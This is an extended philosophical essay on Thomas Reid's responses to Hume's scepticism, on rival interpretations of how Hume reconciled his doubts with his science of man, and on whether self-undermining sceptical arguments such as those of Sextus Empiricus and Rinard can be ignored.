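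Suppose a ship carries two clocks from the same workshop, and nobody has tested either. A navigator who relies on the first and ignores the second, merely because the first can't show that the second is accurate, is being arbitrary. His choice isn't arbitrary if he has seen the second clock stop twice in a week. So the sceptic could answer Reid by pointing to a real difference, such as that our senses are sometimes wrong. Reid replies in his later *Essays*, in a passage Magnus quotes, that all our faculties are fallible and that we go wrong as easily in reasoning as in perceiving. He adds that we usually correct an error of the senses by looking again more carefully, not by reasoning.

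The sceptic's evidence against one faculty also tends to come from other faculties. Descartes doubted his present experience because he remembered similar experiences in dreams. Magnus observes that this argument requires us to trust our memory of the dreams and our ability to tell afterwards that they were dreams. A sceptic who relies on these faculties for his evidence and then dismisses them in his conclusion undermines his own argument.

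The parity argument is therefore strong against a partial sceptic, and Reid thinks most sceptics are partial. He calls Hume "but a half-sceptic" who lost his courage at the last step and went on believing in his own impressions and ideas. Reid says nobody has ever given a reason for that belief. If "semi-sceptics" accept it because they can't help it, they should accept many other beliefs for the same reason.

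This objection is stronger against some other philosophers than against Hume. Someone who doubts his senses but thinks reason secure has no reply unless he can point to a relevant difference between them. Hume can't be accused of favouring reason over the senses, because he had used the regress to cast doubt on reason too. But he is open to the objection when he returns to ordinary observation and causal reasoning to build his science of man. If he may trust them there because nature compels him to, others may trust them in physics and in daily life.

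Even if reason and perception have the same maker, that alone is no reason to trust them. If we learned that a workshop had sold one bad clock, we would be more suspicious of its other clocks. A partial sceptic who is convinced that he has been arbitrary can become consistent either by trusting perception or by distrusting reason too. Reid hopes for the former, but his argument doesn't settle which to choose. Magnus compares it to a result in set theory. Logicians have proved that if the usual axioms are consistent, they remain so when the axiom of choice is added, but they have not proved that the usual axioms are consistent. Similarly, Reid argues that we should trust our senses if we trust our reason, but leaves open whether we should trust our reason.

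Reid's argument therefore doesn't work against a person who doubts everything, since this person trusts no faculty to which Reid could compare the others. Reid acknowledges this. "To such a sceptic I have nothing to say", he writes in the *Inquiry*, and in the *Essays* he concludes that such a person must be "left to enjoy his scepticism". Citing Reid's later first principle that our natural faculties are not fallacious wouldn't help, because the total sceptic doubts that too. Reid can say that the sceptic has no grounds for his doubts, but someone who merely withholds judgement might not claim to have any. Reid's argument applies to him only if he starts to argue for his position, because he is then relying on reason.

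Sir William Hamilton, who edited Reid's works in the nineteenth century, thought that the parity argument could be turned against Reid. In a note that Sneath reprints, Hamilton says that people believe in external things only because they believe that they perceive them directly. As Hamilton reads him, Reid reduces perception to conceiving of an object and believing that it exists. If so, Reid rejects our natural belief that we are directly aware of a tree, yet defends our belief that the tree exists by saying that it is natural. Hamilton calls this absurd, because if the first natural belief is false, the second could just as well be false too. The criticism depends on Hamilton's reading, but in the same section Reid says that we perceive the tree itself, with its trunk and branches, and he never says that an image of it stands in between.

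### Turning the conclusion against the theory of ideas

Reid objected to the principles from which Hume derived his conclusion, in particular the theory of ideas, which Reid also calls the "ideal system". He says in the dedication of the *Inquiry* that Hume's reasoning "appeared to me to be just", so he had to either question those principles or accept the conclusion.

Brookes, in the introduction to his 1997 edition of the *Inquiry*, explains how the theory leads to scepticism about the external world. The theory allows direct knowledge only of our own impressions and ideas, so we would have to infer external things from our sensations. We can't argue from like effects to like causes, because hardness and roundness are nothing like sensations, and we could have had all the same sensations if no bodies had ever existed. We also can't argue that certain sensations have always gone with hard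 bodies in the past, because we would need perception to tell us that there were any hard bodies. Reid agrees with Hume that neither inference works.

Reid sees the history of philosophy since Descartes as leading to this point. He describes Descartes as starting to dig a mine, with scepticism ready to break in on him. Malebranche and Locke dug deeper and found it harder to keep out. Berkeley gave up the material world in the hope of saving the world of spirits, and then Hume drowned both. Reid also compares these philosophers to a traveller who takes a wrong turning onto a good road and is followed by others. When the road ends in a coal-pit, Reid says, it takes no great judgement to see that the traveller has gone wrong.

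This use of Hume is a *reductio*, in which Reid rejects the theory of ideas because it implies that we know nothing of bodies or other minds. His argument therefore doesn't undermine itself, but it is only as strong as his reason for rejecting that result. In the dedication he says that the theory overturns all philosophy, religion, virtue and common sense. That would make the theory very unwelcome, but someone could still think it true.

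A person who is surer of the theory of ideas than of the existence of matter can give up matter and keep the theory. Berkeley did, and Reid had once followed him. The essay *Scottish School of Common Sense* compares Berkeley's solution with Reid's later one. Locke had minds, ideas and a material world. Berkeley removed the material world and Reid removed the ideas, so each was left with a mind in immediate contact with its objects. According to the essay, Reid had no sound reasons for thinking his own solution better. He therefore needed an argument against the theory of ideas that didn't begin from its unwelcome consequences.

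Brookes shows from the manuscripts that for almost twenty years after the *Treatise* appeared, Reid had no answer to Hume except an appeal to common sense. In June 1758 he was still telling the Aberdeen Philosophical Society, a small club he had helped to found, that one may laugh at such a philosophy without being able to show where it goes wrong. A month later he read the society a paper on whether every idea must be a copy of an earlier impression. In a speech in April 1759 he said that the theory of ideas was a mere hypothesis: "formerly I suspected, but now I know for certain".

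In the *Inquiry*, Reid reduces his case to an *experimentum crucis*, a single test meant to decide between two theories. Hume holds that all our simple ideas are copies of impressions. Reid asks whether our conceptions of extension, figure and motion resemble any sensation. He promises to concede to the sceptics if even one of them does, but says that if none does, the ideal system is "a rope of sand". He asks his readers to attend to what they feel when they touch something. The sensation, he says, is no more like the object's hardness or shape than pain is like the point of a sword, or a toothache like a triangle. Since we plainly have conceptions of hardness and shape, and nobody can create a simple conception out of nothing, we must have got them in some way that the theory leaves out.

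Reid had a good reason to rest his whole case on one test. When Hume saw part of the *Inquiry* in draft, he protested that he had argued for his principle, by challenging anyone to find an idea that doesn't correspond to an earlier impression and by pointing out that people born blind have no ideas of colours. As Brookes says, a single exception is enough to meet a challenge of this kind.

But Hume has an answer about extension, the exception Reid chose. In the *Treatise* he says that when we look at a table we receive impressions of coloured points arranged in a certain way, and that our idea of extension copies those points and their arrangement. If impressions of sight are already spread out like this, the idea of extension does resemble an impression, and Hume passes the test. Reid, however, takes a sensation to be a bare feeling, with no more shape than a toothache. The test cannot settle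 which of them is right about sensation, because its result depends on which view we start from.

Hume could also have said that if a supposed idea comes from no impression, it isn't a real idea. Brookes notes that Hume argued this way elsewhere. Reid mocks the procedure as a tribunal of inquisition, which sentences anything that is neither an impression nor a copy of one to pass out of existence. Reid's objection is stronger here. If Hume rejects every counterexample on principle, his challenge to find one is no longer a test. It would also be very odd to tell people who measure fields and draw triangles that they have no idea of extension.

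If Reid's test succeeds, it refutes the claim that all our conceptions are copies of sensations, but a philosopher could still hold that we are never aware of anything outside our own minds. Hamilton also makes this point in his notes. He thinks the test destroys only the clumsy kind of idealism, in which ideas are separate objects that enter the mind from outside, and that it even provides a basis for a later kind, which he associates with the German philosopher Fichte. If our conception of extension comes from our own constitution and not from sensation, it might describe nothing outside us. Reid replies that our constitution makes us believe in extended things whenever we have certain sensations, but this reply relies on the parity argument again.

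Reid also claims more than he can show when he says that Hume's scepticism leans "with its whole weight" on the theory of ideas. Hume's doubts about bodies and minds depend on that theory, but his regress argument does not, so Reid had to answer it separately.

### The letters of 1763

Reid wanted Hume to read his book before publication, and their friend Hugh Blair passed on the manuscript in parts. Hume was not pleased at first, and wished that parsons would go back to worrying one another and leave philosophers to argue politely. In his early comments, which Brookes prints, he found too many digressions and thought that Reid was leading philosophy back to innate ideas.

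On 25 February 1763 Hume wrote to Reid himself, in a much friendlier tone. He said he had read the work with great pleasure and could find only one fault in its English, a misuse of the verb "hinder". If Reid had succeeded in clearing up these subjects, Hume would be "so vain as to pretend to a share of the Praise", because his own errors, being at least coherent, might have led Reid to look more strictly at principles that, Hume pointed out, were the common ones.

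Reid replied on 18 March that he would always call himself Hume's disciple in metaphysics. He had never thought of questioning the principles behind Hume's system until he saw what Hume deduced from them. If they were solid, he wrote, the system must stand. If anyone ever demolished it, Hume would deserve much of the credit because he had given his critics a definite target.

Letters between courteous opponents are weak evidence of what either of them privately thought, and Hume took care to write "if". The abstract of *Hume's 'compleat answer to dr Reid'* recalls that in 1775 he described a note disowning the *Treatise* as a "compleat Answer" to Reid. But the letters do show the two men agreeing that Hume had reasoned well from principles that other philosophers shared. Their dispute was therefore about whether those principles are true, and Reid's jokes about Pyrrho and his cook have no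 bearing on that question.

### Did Reid miss the point?

Immanuel Kant thought that Reid, James Oswald, James Beattie and even Joseph Priestley had completely missed Hume's problem. In the *Prolegomena to Any Future Metaphysics* (1783), he says that Hume interrupted his "dogmatic slumber", and he complains that these critics should have looked more deeply into the nature of reason but found it more convenient to appeal to the common sense of mankind. Kant accepts the use of common sense in judgements about immediate experience, but not in metaphysics. Henry Sidgwick, who sympathised with Reid, reports the complaint in *The Philosophy of Common Sense* (1895).

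Kant had in mind Hume's questions about where we get the concept of a cause and whether reason can justify it independently of experience. Kant says Hume never doubted that the concept is useful and even indispensable, so anyone who insists that everybody believes in causes is defending something Hume had not attacked.

Christianity Today's *Analyzing an 'insidious legacy'* replies to Kant and calls it a widespread misconception that Reid took Hume to be denying our ordinary beliefs and then defended them one by one. The article blames this misunderstanding largely on Reid's followers, such as Beattie, and his critics, such as Priestley, and counts Kant among the philosophers it misled. Galen Strawson's *What's so good about Reid?*, in the London Review of Books, emphasises how much Reid and Kant had in common. Hume had woken both from a dogmatic slumber, and both answered him by claiming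 that we have immediate knowledge of the physical world.

The *Inquiry* gives some support to each side. When Reid laughs at Hume for relapsing into ordinary belief, he is attacking something Hume had freely admitted. But when he argues against the theory of ideas, Reid tries to do what Kant says nobody did. He grants Hume's inferences, looks for the assumption behind them, and proposes a different account of how we acquire our conceptions.

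Kant has a better case about causes. Reid includes the steadiness of the course of nature among the things a physicist has to take for granted, and says that the only reason we can give for such first principles is that our constitution compels us to accept them. Hume had already said that custom compels us to expect the future to be like the past, and he wanted to know whether we also have a reason to expect it.

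## Could Hume keep both his doubts and his science?

Hume carried on with his science despite his doubts. In Books 2 and 3 of the *Treatise* he explains the passions and morals by observation and causal reasoning, and he later wrote about politics, economics and religion in the same way. Yet he had ended Book 1 by saying that the understanding, acting alone, destroys every belief. Hume's psychology is naturalistic, meaning it explains our beliefs by ordinary causes such as habit. If his scepticism is as severe as it often seems, it is hard to see how this psychology could survive it. Scholars call this the Kemp Smith problem, after Norman Kemp Smith, whose influential book on Hume appeared in 1941. Hsueh Qu, in his survey *Hume's Epistemology*, finds that this problem dominates the study of Hume's theory of knowledge.

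A weather forecaster might argue in print that no forecast deserves belief, then publish another forecast the next morning. Perhaps he enjoys the work, forgets his argument while he is doing it, only meant to discredit his competitors, or has since found a mistake in the argument. Any of these would explain why he carried on, but only some of them would give us a reason to believe his new forecast.

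### Following appearances

Richard Popkin and Robert Fogelin read Hume as a Pyrrhonian, who acts on how things appear to him without claiming to know how they really are. Such a person steps aside for a cart because a cart appears to be coming, so he doesn't need the attendants in Reid's stories about Pyrrho. This reading makes sense of Hume's despair and fits the last paragraphs of the *Conclusion of this book*, where Hume says a true sceptic is diffident about his doubts as well as his convictions.

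The main difficulty is explaining why Hume went back to philosophy. If his account of pride is no better supported than its denial, there seems little point in writing it down. Qu's survey reports Mark Collier's complaint that Hume would then be worse off than the ancient philosophers he criticises, who at least didn't know that their efforts were futile. Ainslie adds that Hume repeatedly refers in Books 2 and 3 to his conclusions from Book 1, which is odd if he thought them worthless. A Pyrrhonian Hume can answer that the work pleased him, but this gives his readers no reason to believe the results.

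Popkin and Fogelin also helped develop a different reading, on which Hume moves between incompatible standpoints. In his study he feels the force of the sceptical arguments, but when he is observing people he doesn't, and so doesn't need to answer them. The evidence is again in the *Conclusion*, where Hume passes within five paragraphs from melancholy and delirium, through spleen and indolence, to curiosity and ambition.

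This describes Hume's moods well, but it doesn't establish which of them we should trust. If both standpoints are equally valid, Hume's science has no more authority than his verdict that no science deserves belief. Another critic, Campbell, objects that a single narrator narrates the whole *Conclusion*. The Hume who returns to philosophy remembers the arguments that made him despair, so he ought to address them.

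### Doubts meant for other philosophers

Annette Baier thinks Hume isn't speaking for himself when he despairs. On her reading, he uses the sceptical arguments to discredit a picture of the mind in which the intellect works without feeling or habit. Scholars who read Hume this way usually rely on an earlier passage in which he distinguishes ordinary people, false philosophers and true philosophers. If only false philosophy leads to despair, Hume's own science is safe. His argument would then be a *reductio* of his rivals' views, much like Reid's *reductio* of the theory of ideas.

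This works best for the regress, since Hume says that the understanding destroys belief when it acts *alone*. It works less well for his doubts about bodies and causes, because he drew those from his own account of how we come to believe in them. Ainslie objects that it is unclear why Hume goes on calling himself a sceptic if the doubts never troubled his own beliefs.

Ainslie's own reading is related, but he thinks the struggle was real. When we use our faculties to examine themselves, we temporarily disrupt them, as people stumble on the stairs when they think about where to put each foot. Ainslie calls this "reflective interference". The false philosopher takes this disruption as proof that our faculties cannot work. Hume came to understand what caused it and concluded that philosophy is optional and can neither justify nor discredit our basic capacities.

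Qu finds this promising, but he doubts Ainslie's claim that Hume regarded the regress as self-undermining. If Hume had disposed of the regress this way, he should not have needed to bring it back in the dangerous dilemma. It is also unclear whether interference accounts for the regress. Many people find long proofs disorienting, but that doesn't make the proofs unsound. Ainslie's Hume may continue his science, but he has no philosophical answer to someone who asks whether to believe it.

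### Beliefs that nobody can give up

Kemp Smith resolved the conflict by reading Hume as subordinating reason to feeling and instinct. On this reading, our beliefs in bodies and causes are "natural beliefs", which are not open to doubt because no argument can remove them. Peter Strawson similarly wrote in 1985 that sceptical doubts are idle because they are powerless against nature. Hume's comparison of judging with breathing supports this reading. So does the opening of his section on the senses, where he says that it is vain to ask whether there are bodies, because we must take their existence for granted in all our reasoning.

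Defenders of this reading often move from "we can't stop believing this" to "we are right to believe it" by relying on the principle that people can only be obliged to do what they are able to do. If nobody can give up believing in bodies, nobody has a duty to. Qu argues that Hume rejected this principle. Even if he accepted it, it would only excuse the belief, not show that it is right, just as it would excuse a gambler who can't stop feeling that black is due.

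Millican (2025), in *Hume, Naturalism and Scepticism*, argues that Hume does not hold that nature defeats scepticism. He distinguishes explaining beliefs by their natural causes, which Hume certainly does, from justifying beliefs by their naturalness, and looks for the second in Hume's treatment of particular topics. Bodies seem the most favourable case for Kemp Smith. But near the end of the section on the senses, Hume says he had meant to conclude that we should have implicit faith in the senses and is now inclined to have none. Hume thinks the ordinary belief in bodies is false as well as unproved, because people mistake their own interrupted perceptions for lasting objects. The only remedy he offers is "Carelessness and in-attention", which would stop someone worrying about the problem without solving it.

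Causation doesn't fit the story either, because Hume doesn't treat it as a sceptical problem. He traces the idea of necessary connection to its source, defines "cause", and sets out rules for judging causes and effects. The regress fits better, since a natural weakness of the mind does protect us from it. But Hume left it out of the *Enquiry*, probably because he had seen the flaw, as Millican thinks.

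Millican mentions in a note that anthropologists and child psychologists have found systematic scientific thinking to be far from natural to human beings. This is awkward for Kemp Smith's solution, because even if irresistible beliefs need no defence, most of Hume's science can be doubted and so still needs one. Perhaps nobody can help believing in tables, but anyone can doubt Hume's theory that belief is a lively idea, as Reid did.

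### Habits that happen to be reliable

Frederick Schmitt and Louis Loeb read Hume as an externalist, for whom a belief can be justified by a good source even if the believer can't show that the source is good. They concentrate on Part 3 of Book 1, where Hume describes the workings of custom with evident approval. On Schmitt's reading, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs; on Loeb's, if the process produces steady and stable beliefs. On either reading, Hume doesn't have to refute the sceptic. If custom is in fact a good source, his beliefs about the passions may be justified even though he can't prove that it is.

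Qu calls this an elegant answer but reports the common suspicion that it is anachronistic, because philosophers in Hume's time didn't think of justification in this way. The answer also has less support in the *Conclusion* than in Part 3. Someone who held Schmitt's view would not need to despair at being unable to defend his faculties, since he could be justified without defending them. Loeb's version has the further difficulty that stability alone gives us little reason to think a belief is true. People in an isolated village, for example, may hold the same false belief all their lives without wavering.

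### The Title Principle

Don Garrett's reading starts from a remark in the eleventh paragraph of the *Conclusion*, which Hume makes once his despair has turned into idle bad temper. Hume says we ought to assent to reason when it is lively and "mixes itself with some propensity", and that otherwise it "never can have any title to operate upon us". Garrett named this the Title Principle. A propensity is an inclination, such as curiosity, and reasoning is lively when its conclusions strike us with some force.

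Suppose an astronomer does a long calculation to find when a comet will return. She wants to know the answer, so her reasoning stays lively and she ought to accept the result. Then she starts Hume's regress, estimating how reliable she is, how reliable that estimate is, and so on. By the fourth estimate her reasoning has become faint and she has no wish to continue, so it has no title to change her mind. So the principle admits science and excludes the regress, whereas Hume's earlier rule against all elaborate reasoning would exclude both. Qu thinks the principle's great advantage is that it lets us read the *Conclusion* as one connected story, in which Hume tries a rule, fails, despairs, and then finds a better one.

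But wanting to know when the comet will return is a reason to do the calculation, not a reason to think that the comet will come back in May. A defender of the principle can answer that the astronomer believes the date because of her calculation, and that her curiosity only determines which questions she pursues. That is a good answer about the comet, but it doesn't deal with the regress. If the regress is sound, she has no evidence for the date, and finding the regress tedious doesn't give her any. Under the principle, whether someone should accept the regress also depends on whether it interests them, so a philosopher who is fascinated by it, as Hume evidently was for a while, ought to accept it.

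Qu also objects that the principle seems to let in superstition, which can combine reasoning with strong inclinations too. Garrett disputes this. Hume prefers philosophy to superstition because philosophy is safer, but Qu points out that elsewhere he condemns people who reject an opinion because of its dangerous consequences. Qu also sees no reason to expect that our inclinations will lead us to the truth, and no good reason for Hume to adopt the principle except that it gives roughly the results he wanted.

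In 2015 Garrett offered a basis for the principle that would meet this last objection. Hume thinks people have a moral sense, which responds to pleasure and pain. Garrett suggests that the liveliness of our beliefs is a similar response, to truth and probable truth. If he is right, the astronomer's lively conviction is some evidence about the comet, and the principle does give her a reason to believe. But Hume complains at the start of the *Conclusion* that liveliness seems to have little to do with truth. Garrett's Hume needs an answer to that complaint, and the Title Principle alone doesn't provide one.

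Others connect the principle with Hume's ethics. Hume thinks virtues are qualities that are useful or agreeable to ourselves or others, and Michael Ridge reads him as defending science and philosophy on the same grounds. The *Conclusion* supports this reading, since Hume says there that he would lose a pleasure if he gave up philosophy. But he also insists in Book 3 that "laudable" and "reasonable" don't mean the same thing. An inquiry may be laudable because it is pleasant and harmless, but its results could still be false.

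Without Garrett's later addition, the Title Principle gives us a motive to inquire and permission to ignore doubts that don't interest us, but no reason to believe what we find. If the regress is a bad argument, as Reid and Millican think, the astronomer can ignore it for that reason and doesn't need the principle.

### A milder scepticism

Hume does not use the Title Principle when he returns to scepticism in Section 12 of the *Enquiry*. Earlier in that book he even praises a sceptical philosophy that cannot "mingle itself with any natural affection or propensity". He also leaves out the regress and the dangerous dilemma, and he writes calmly. Garrett thinks the omission of the regress explains this. Without the regress, reason no longer destroys itself, so Hume can simply recommend assenting to it.

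Section 12 begins with a kind of scepticism that Hume attributes to Descartes, which advises us to doubt all our faculties until we have proved from some infallible principle that we can trust them. Hume calls this *antecedent* scepticism because it comes before inquiry. He replies that there is no such principle, and that even if there were, we could only draw conclusions from it by using the faculties we were supposed to doubt. *Consequent* scepticism comes after inquiry, when people believe they have discovered that their faculties are defective. For example, an oar looks bent in water, but Hume thinks this shows only that we must correct the evidence of the senses by reason.

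Hume calls the extreme kind of consequent scepticism, which rejects our faculties wholesale, Pyrrhonism. His own "mitigated" scepticism is the view that we should always reason with some doubt, caution and modesty, and should keep to subjects that suit "the narrow capacity of human understanding", which means common life and daily experience. This rules out speculation about the origin of worlds. At the end of the section, he tells his readers to burn books of theology and metaphysics that contain neither mathematics nor reasoning from experience.

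Hume's limits on inquiry need a justification. Terence Penelhum asks how Hume can recommend the reflections of common life if they are no easier to justify than metaphysics, and Kenneth Winkler admits that he can't see what Hume's reason could be. Qu offers one in *Hume's Internalist Epistemology in EHU 12*. By rejecting antecedent scepticism, Hume gives all our faculties a default authority. We then use them to find out how reliable they are, in which conditions and on which subjects, and we limit inquiry to where they have worked. On this view, the Pyrrhonian makes two mistakes. He uses a faculty on a subject it can't handle, and when it fails he distrusts it everywhere, like someone who decides that his bathroom scales can't weigh people because they read zero when he put a letter on them.

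Qu's main evidence that custom has passed this test is a passage in Section 5, where Hume speaks of a "pre-established harmony" between the course of nature and our ideas. Qu admits that the remark is somewhat ironic. Millican also pointed out to him that using custom to test custom looks circular. Qu answers that default authority entitles us to begin such a test, and our evidence of custom's reliability then justifies us. On Schmitt's interpretation, by contrast, Hume would be justified only by custom's actual reliability, whatever the evidence.

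Hume also says several things that don't easily fit Qu's reading. He writes that Pyrrhonian principles are difficult, "if not impossible", to refute in the schools, and that people cannot satisfy themselves about the foundations of their reasoning. Qu takes this to mean that the doubts are unanswerable only for those who have already adopted the Pyrrhonian's method. But Hume calls a practical point his "chief and most confounding objection", which suggests that he wasn't relying on a theoretical refutation.

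Millican builds his interpretation on this practical objection. The sceptic observes that we can't prove that the future will resemble the past. Hume asks what good would come of acting on this, and says that human life would end if everyone did. If the sceptic agrees, he admits that his advice would be disastrous, and if he refuses to make any predictions, he can't promise that it would benefit us. Millican adds that we have discovered only that we can't prove the basic assumption behind reasoning from experience, not that such reasoning misleads us, and that this is no reason to withdraw our default trust in it.

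The objection would still apply if people could live as sceptics, so Hume isn't simply saying that nature is too strong for them. But its practical half only gives us a reason not to give up reasoning from experience altogether. Any particular belief, such as a theory of pride, would still need its own evidence. The default trust matters more for Hume's science, because it lets him treat his observations of people as evidence.

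### The answer to Reid

In 1775 Hume asked his publisher to add a note, the *Advertisement*, to the volume containing the *Enquiry*. In it (available on Hume Texts Online), he calls the *Treatise* a "juvenile work" that he never acknowledged, and complains that his critics have directed "all their batteries" against it. He called the note a "compleat Answer" to Reid and to the "bigoted silly Fellow" Beattie. As Qu points out, both men read Hume as an unmitigated sceptic, so he probably had Section 12 partly in mind.

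Whether the answer is complete depends on how much Hume's views had changed. Qu thinks that the *Enquiry* contains a different and much better theory of knowledge, and Millican's explanation for the missing regress also suggests that Hume changed his mind. But the *Advertisement* says that most of the principles and reasonings in the later volume were already in the *Treatise*, and that Hume had corrected some negligence in the reasoning and more in the expression. In 1751 he had told his friend Gilbert Elliot that the philosophical principles of the two books were the same.

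Hume has a good answer to Reid's complaint that he had promised a system of the sciences and left no science intact. Without the regress, nothing in the *Enquiry* obliges him to say that reason destroys all belief. He also comes close to agreeing with Reid about where to begin. Qu explains that Hume's default authority has to cover every faculty because it would be arbitrary to trust some and not others before we have investigated any of them. Reid said much the same of reason and perception, arguing that both came "out of the same shop".

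But Reid's main target was the theory of ideas, and the *Enquiry* keeps it. Hume still says that "nothing can ever be present to the mind but an image or perception". His evidence is that a table seems to shrink as we walk away from it while the real table stays the same size. This argument is weak, because a table that keeps its size ought to look smaller from farther away. Hume then repeats that experience can't tell us whether external objects cause our perceptions. On Qu's reading, Hume places that question outside the limits of inquiry, and relies on his senses to tell him that the table is brown without deciding whether it exists when nobody perceives it. The sciences probably can't leave open whether things exist unperceived. Astronomers say that the moon keeps to its orbit when nobody is looking, and geologists describe rocks that formed before there were any observers. The *Advertisement*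 therefore leaves Reid's criticism of the theory of ideas unanswered.

### A science to believe or a science to enjoy

If Hume was a Pyrrhonian, or moved between standpoints without ranking them, he enjoyed his science but nobody else had reason to believe it. Ridge's reading has much the same result, except that Hume's enjoyment counts in the science's favour. Garrett's reading also has much the same result, unless liveliness is a sign of truth. On Kemp Smith's reading, Hume can keep his belief in tables, but he can't defend his theory of belief as irresistible. On Ainslie's reading, Hume may pursue philosophy or leave it alone, but he has no philosophical ground for telling anyone else to accept its results.

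On Baier's reading, Hume's science deserves belief provided that the doubts depend on his rivals' assumptions and not on his own. On Schmitt's, it deserves belief if custom is in fact reliable, and on Loeb's, if stable beliefs are good enough. Qu and Millican read the *Enquiry* as giving a more direct defence. Hume may treat his observations of people as evidence because nobody has shown that such evidence generally misleads us, and he should give up any result that further observation counts against. In 1739 he had hoped that the science of man would be the foundation of the other sciences. This defence doesn't make it one, because the other sciences can also trust their evidence by default.

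## If a sceptical argument defeats itself, may we ignore it?

Hume knew and rejected the common reply to arguments against reason, that they use reason and so fail by their own standard. If this reply were good enough, nobody would need to look for the mistake in his regress. At the end of *Of scepticism with regard to reason* he describes people who dismiss the sceptics "without enquiry or examination". They say that if the sceptic's reasoning is strong, it proves that reason has some authority, and if it is weak, it can't discredit everything we conclude. Reid posed a closely related dilemma when he asked why we should reason at all if our faculties yield no truth.

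The dismissers are right that a weak sceptical argument gives us no cause to distrust reason. Reid and Millican think the regress is such an argument, but they reached this view by examining it, which the dismissers want to avoid. The dismissers are less convincing about strong arguments. One good piece of reasoning doesn't show that reason is generally trustworthy, just as one correct reading doesn't show that a gauge works. Besides, anyone who trusts reason has to take a strong argument seriously, whatever it concludes.

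### Purgatives and ladders

Sextus Empiricus, a Greek physician and sceptic who lived around 200 AD, faced a similar reply. In *Against the Logicians* he collects many arguments that there is no such thing as proof. His opponents, whom he calls dogmatists because they hold definite doctrines, ask whether his case against proof is itself a proof. They argue that if it isn't, nobody has to believe it, and if it is, at least one proof exists.

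Sextus asks the dogmatists to answer their own question. If they say that his case against proof isn't a proof, they may refuse to accept that there are no proofs, but they haven't shown that there are any, just as a prosecutor who fails to prove that the defendant committed a crime hasn't shown that somebody else did. This leaves the question open, which suits Sextus, because his usual method is to set equally convincing arguments against each other until people suspend judgement. He claims only that the arguments against proof persuade him for the moment, and he readily admits that the arguments on the other side are strong too.

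If the dogmatists say instead that Sextus's case against proof is itself a proof, he suggests that it might be an exception to its own conclusion, just as people who call Zeus the father of gods and men don't mean that he fathered himself. This is a poor answer unless Sextus can explain why his objections to all other proofs don't apply to this one.

Sextus's more famous answer is that the argument may remove itself together with every other proof. He compares it to a fire that goes out after consuming the wood, a purgative that leaves the body with the fluids it drives out, and a ladder that someone kicks over after climbing it. He says that in each case the thing's disappearance doesn't undo what it did. If "there are no proofs" were self-refuting, it would be false and there would be proofs after all, but if the argument for it merely undermines itself, we are left with no proof on either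 side.

These comparisons would not help a philosopher who wanted to establish that scepticism is true. A purgative works whether or not the patient has a reason to take it, but an argument is supposed to give us a reason. Woods complained that self-effacing arguments leave us without one. Sextus can answer that he suspends judgement because the arguments he still finds persuasive are balanced, not because of the proof he has discarded. That is a good answer for him, but a reader who finds the arguments for proof much more convincing than those against it has no such reason to suspend judgement.

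### Reason on the throne

Hume gives a less reassuring answer to those who dismiss such arguments. He compares reason to a queen with absolute authority. Her enemy has to rely on that authority, because he uses rational arguments to show that reason is deceptive. These arguments give him a "patent", a document with her signature and seal, which at first has as much authority as she does. But the patent denies that she has any authority, so the more people accept it, the less authority she and the patent have. Hume thinks both lose authority together until neither has any.

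Hume says that sceptical arguments can't destroy themselves until they have destroyed all conviction, and that nature, luckily, weakens them long before this happens. The dismissers expect reason to regain its authority once the sceptic's argument has collapsed, but on his account reason would itself have been destroyed by then.

Ainslie and Qu disagree about whether Hume regarded the regress as self-undermining, and this passage is central to their dispute. Ainslie is right that Hume expects the regress to lose its authority along with reason. But Hume also denies that this would rescue us, which explains why he still considers the regress dangerous a few sections later. The passage therefore gives little support to the view that Hume dismissed the regress because it undermines itself.

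A weakness of Hume's picture is its assumption that the two sides begin with equal force and that any loss of force on one side brings an equal loss on the other. If the regress is a bad argument, reason need not lose any force. Even a good argument against a faculty may reduce our trust in it by a definite amount and no further, as a calculation later in this section illustrates.

### Arguing from premises one doesn't believe

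Sextus can argue with people who believe that there are proofs without believing it himself. Suppose a traveller who distrusts all timetables shows a stationmaster that, according to the station's own timetable, the morning train arrives twenty minutes before it departs. This is a problem for the stationmaster, who believes both times, but not for the traveller, who believes neither. The stationmaster can't solve it by complaining that the traveller has used a timetable to discredit timetables.

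The traveller has shown that at least one of the times is wrong, but not which. The same is true whenever a contradiction follows by good steps from several premises. The probabilities that each premise is false must add up to at least 1. If the stationmaster is 99% sure of the departure time, he can be at most 1% sure of the arrival time. If a contradiction follows from four premises, nobody can consistently be more than 75% sure of all four. But the contradiction doesn't show how to divide the doubt among the premises, so the stationmaster has to watch the trains to find out which time is wrong.

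The sceptic faces the same limit as the traveller. If he derives an absurd result from what we believe, the mistake may be our trust in our faculties or a less obvious claim he got us to accept, such as that reason requires an endless series of corrections. Critics who show that the sceptic's own beliefs undermine each other face the same limit, as with the four claims that cannot all be true.

### From the external world to long arguments

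Many philosophers think that nobody could argue a convinced sceptic out of scepticism. Rinard quotes Timothy Williamson's remark that philosophical treatments of scepticism are "better at prevention than at cure". She tries to argue sceptics about the external world out of their scepticism, using only premises they could accept.

She starts from the sceptic's own argument. It compares the normal situation, in which the world is much as you believe it to be, with one in which you are a bodiless brain in a vat and everything seems exactly the same to you. It has four premises:

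1. Your basic evidence about the external world consists only of how that world appears to you.
2. This evidence is neutral between the two situations, because both predict it equally well.
3. Neither situation is more worthy of belief apart from the evidence.
4. If you aren't justified in believing something, you aren't justified in believing anything that you know entails it.

The first three premises imply that you aren't justified in believing that you aren't a brain in a vat. Having hands entails not being a bodiless brain, so by the fourth premise you aren't justified in believing that you have hands.

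Rinard then supposes that the people who run the vat can afford to keep your brain going for only one minute, so they give it a lifetime of false memories. If we replace "the external world" with "the past" in the four premises, and the original vat with this cheaper one, the same reasoning shows that you aren't justified in believing most of what you believe about the past. A sceptic who accepts the argument about the external world but rejects this one would be arbitrary, much like the partial sceptic whom Reid criticised for trusting reason but not perception.

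Doubt about the past leads to doubt about what Rinard calls complex reasoning, which has too many steps for anyone to hold in mind at once. A sceptic about the past who finishes a long proof is like Candace, whose drug left her unable to trust her memory of a proof. For all he knows, he hasn't existed long enough to have done it. So he must also hold that complex reasoning never justifies a belief. But he needed complex reasoning to reach that conclusion. He ends up believing something while believing that he ought not to believe it, which Rinard argues is irrational. Sider's student handout, *Rinard*, reduces the core of the argument to three premises. If it is rational to accept scepticism about the external world, it is rational to accept scepticism about the past. If it is rational to accept scepticism about the past, it is rational to accept scepticism about complex reasoning. But it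 is not rational to accept scepticism about complex reasoning. It follows that it is not rational to accept scepticism about the external world.

Rinard also rules out suspending judgement, using the argument about the man looking at his hands. She adds that for any claim, at least one attitude we might take to it must be rationally permissible. So if we should neither believe scepticism nor suspend judgement on it, we should believe that it is false.

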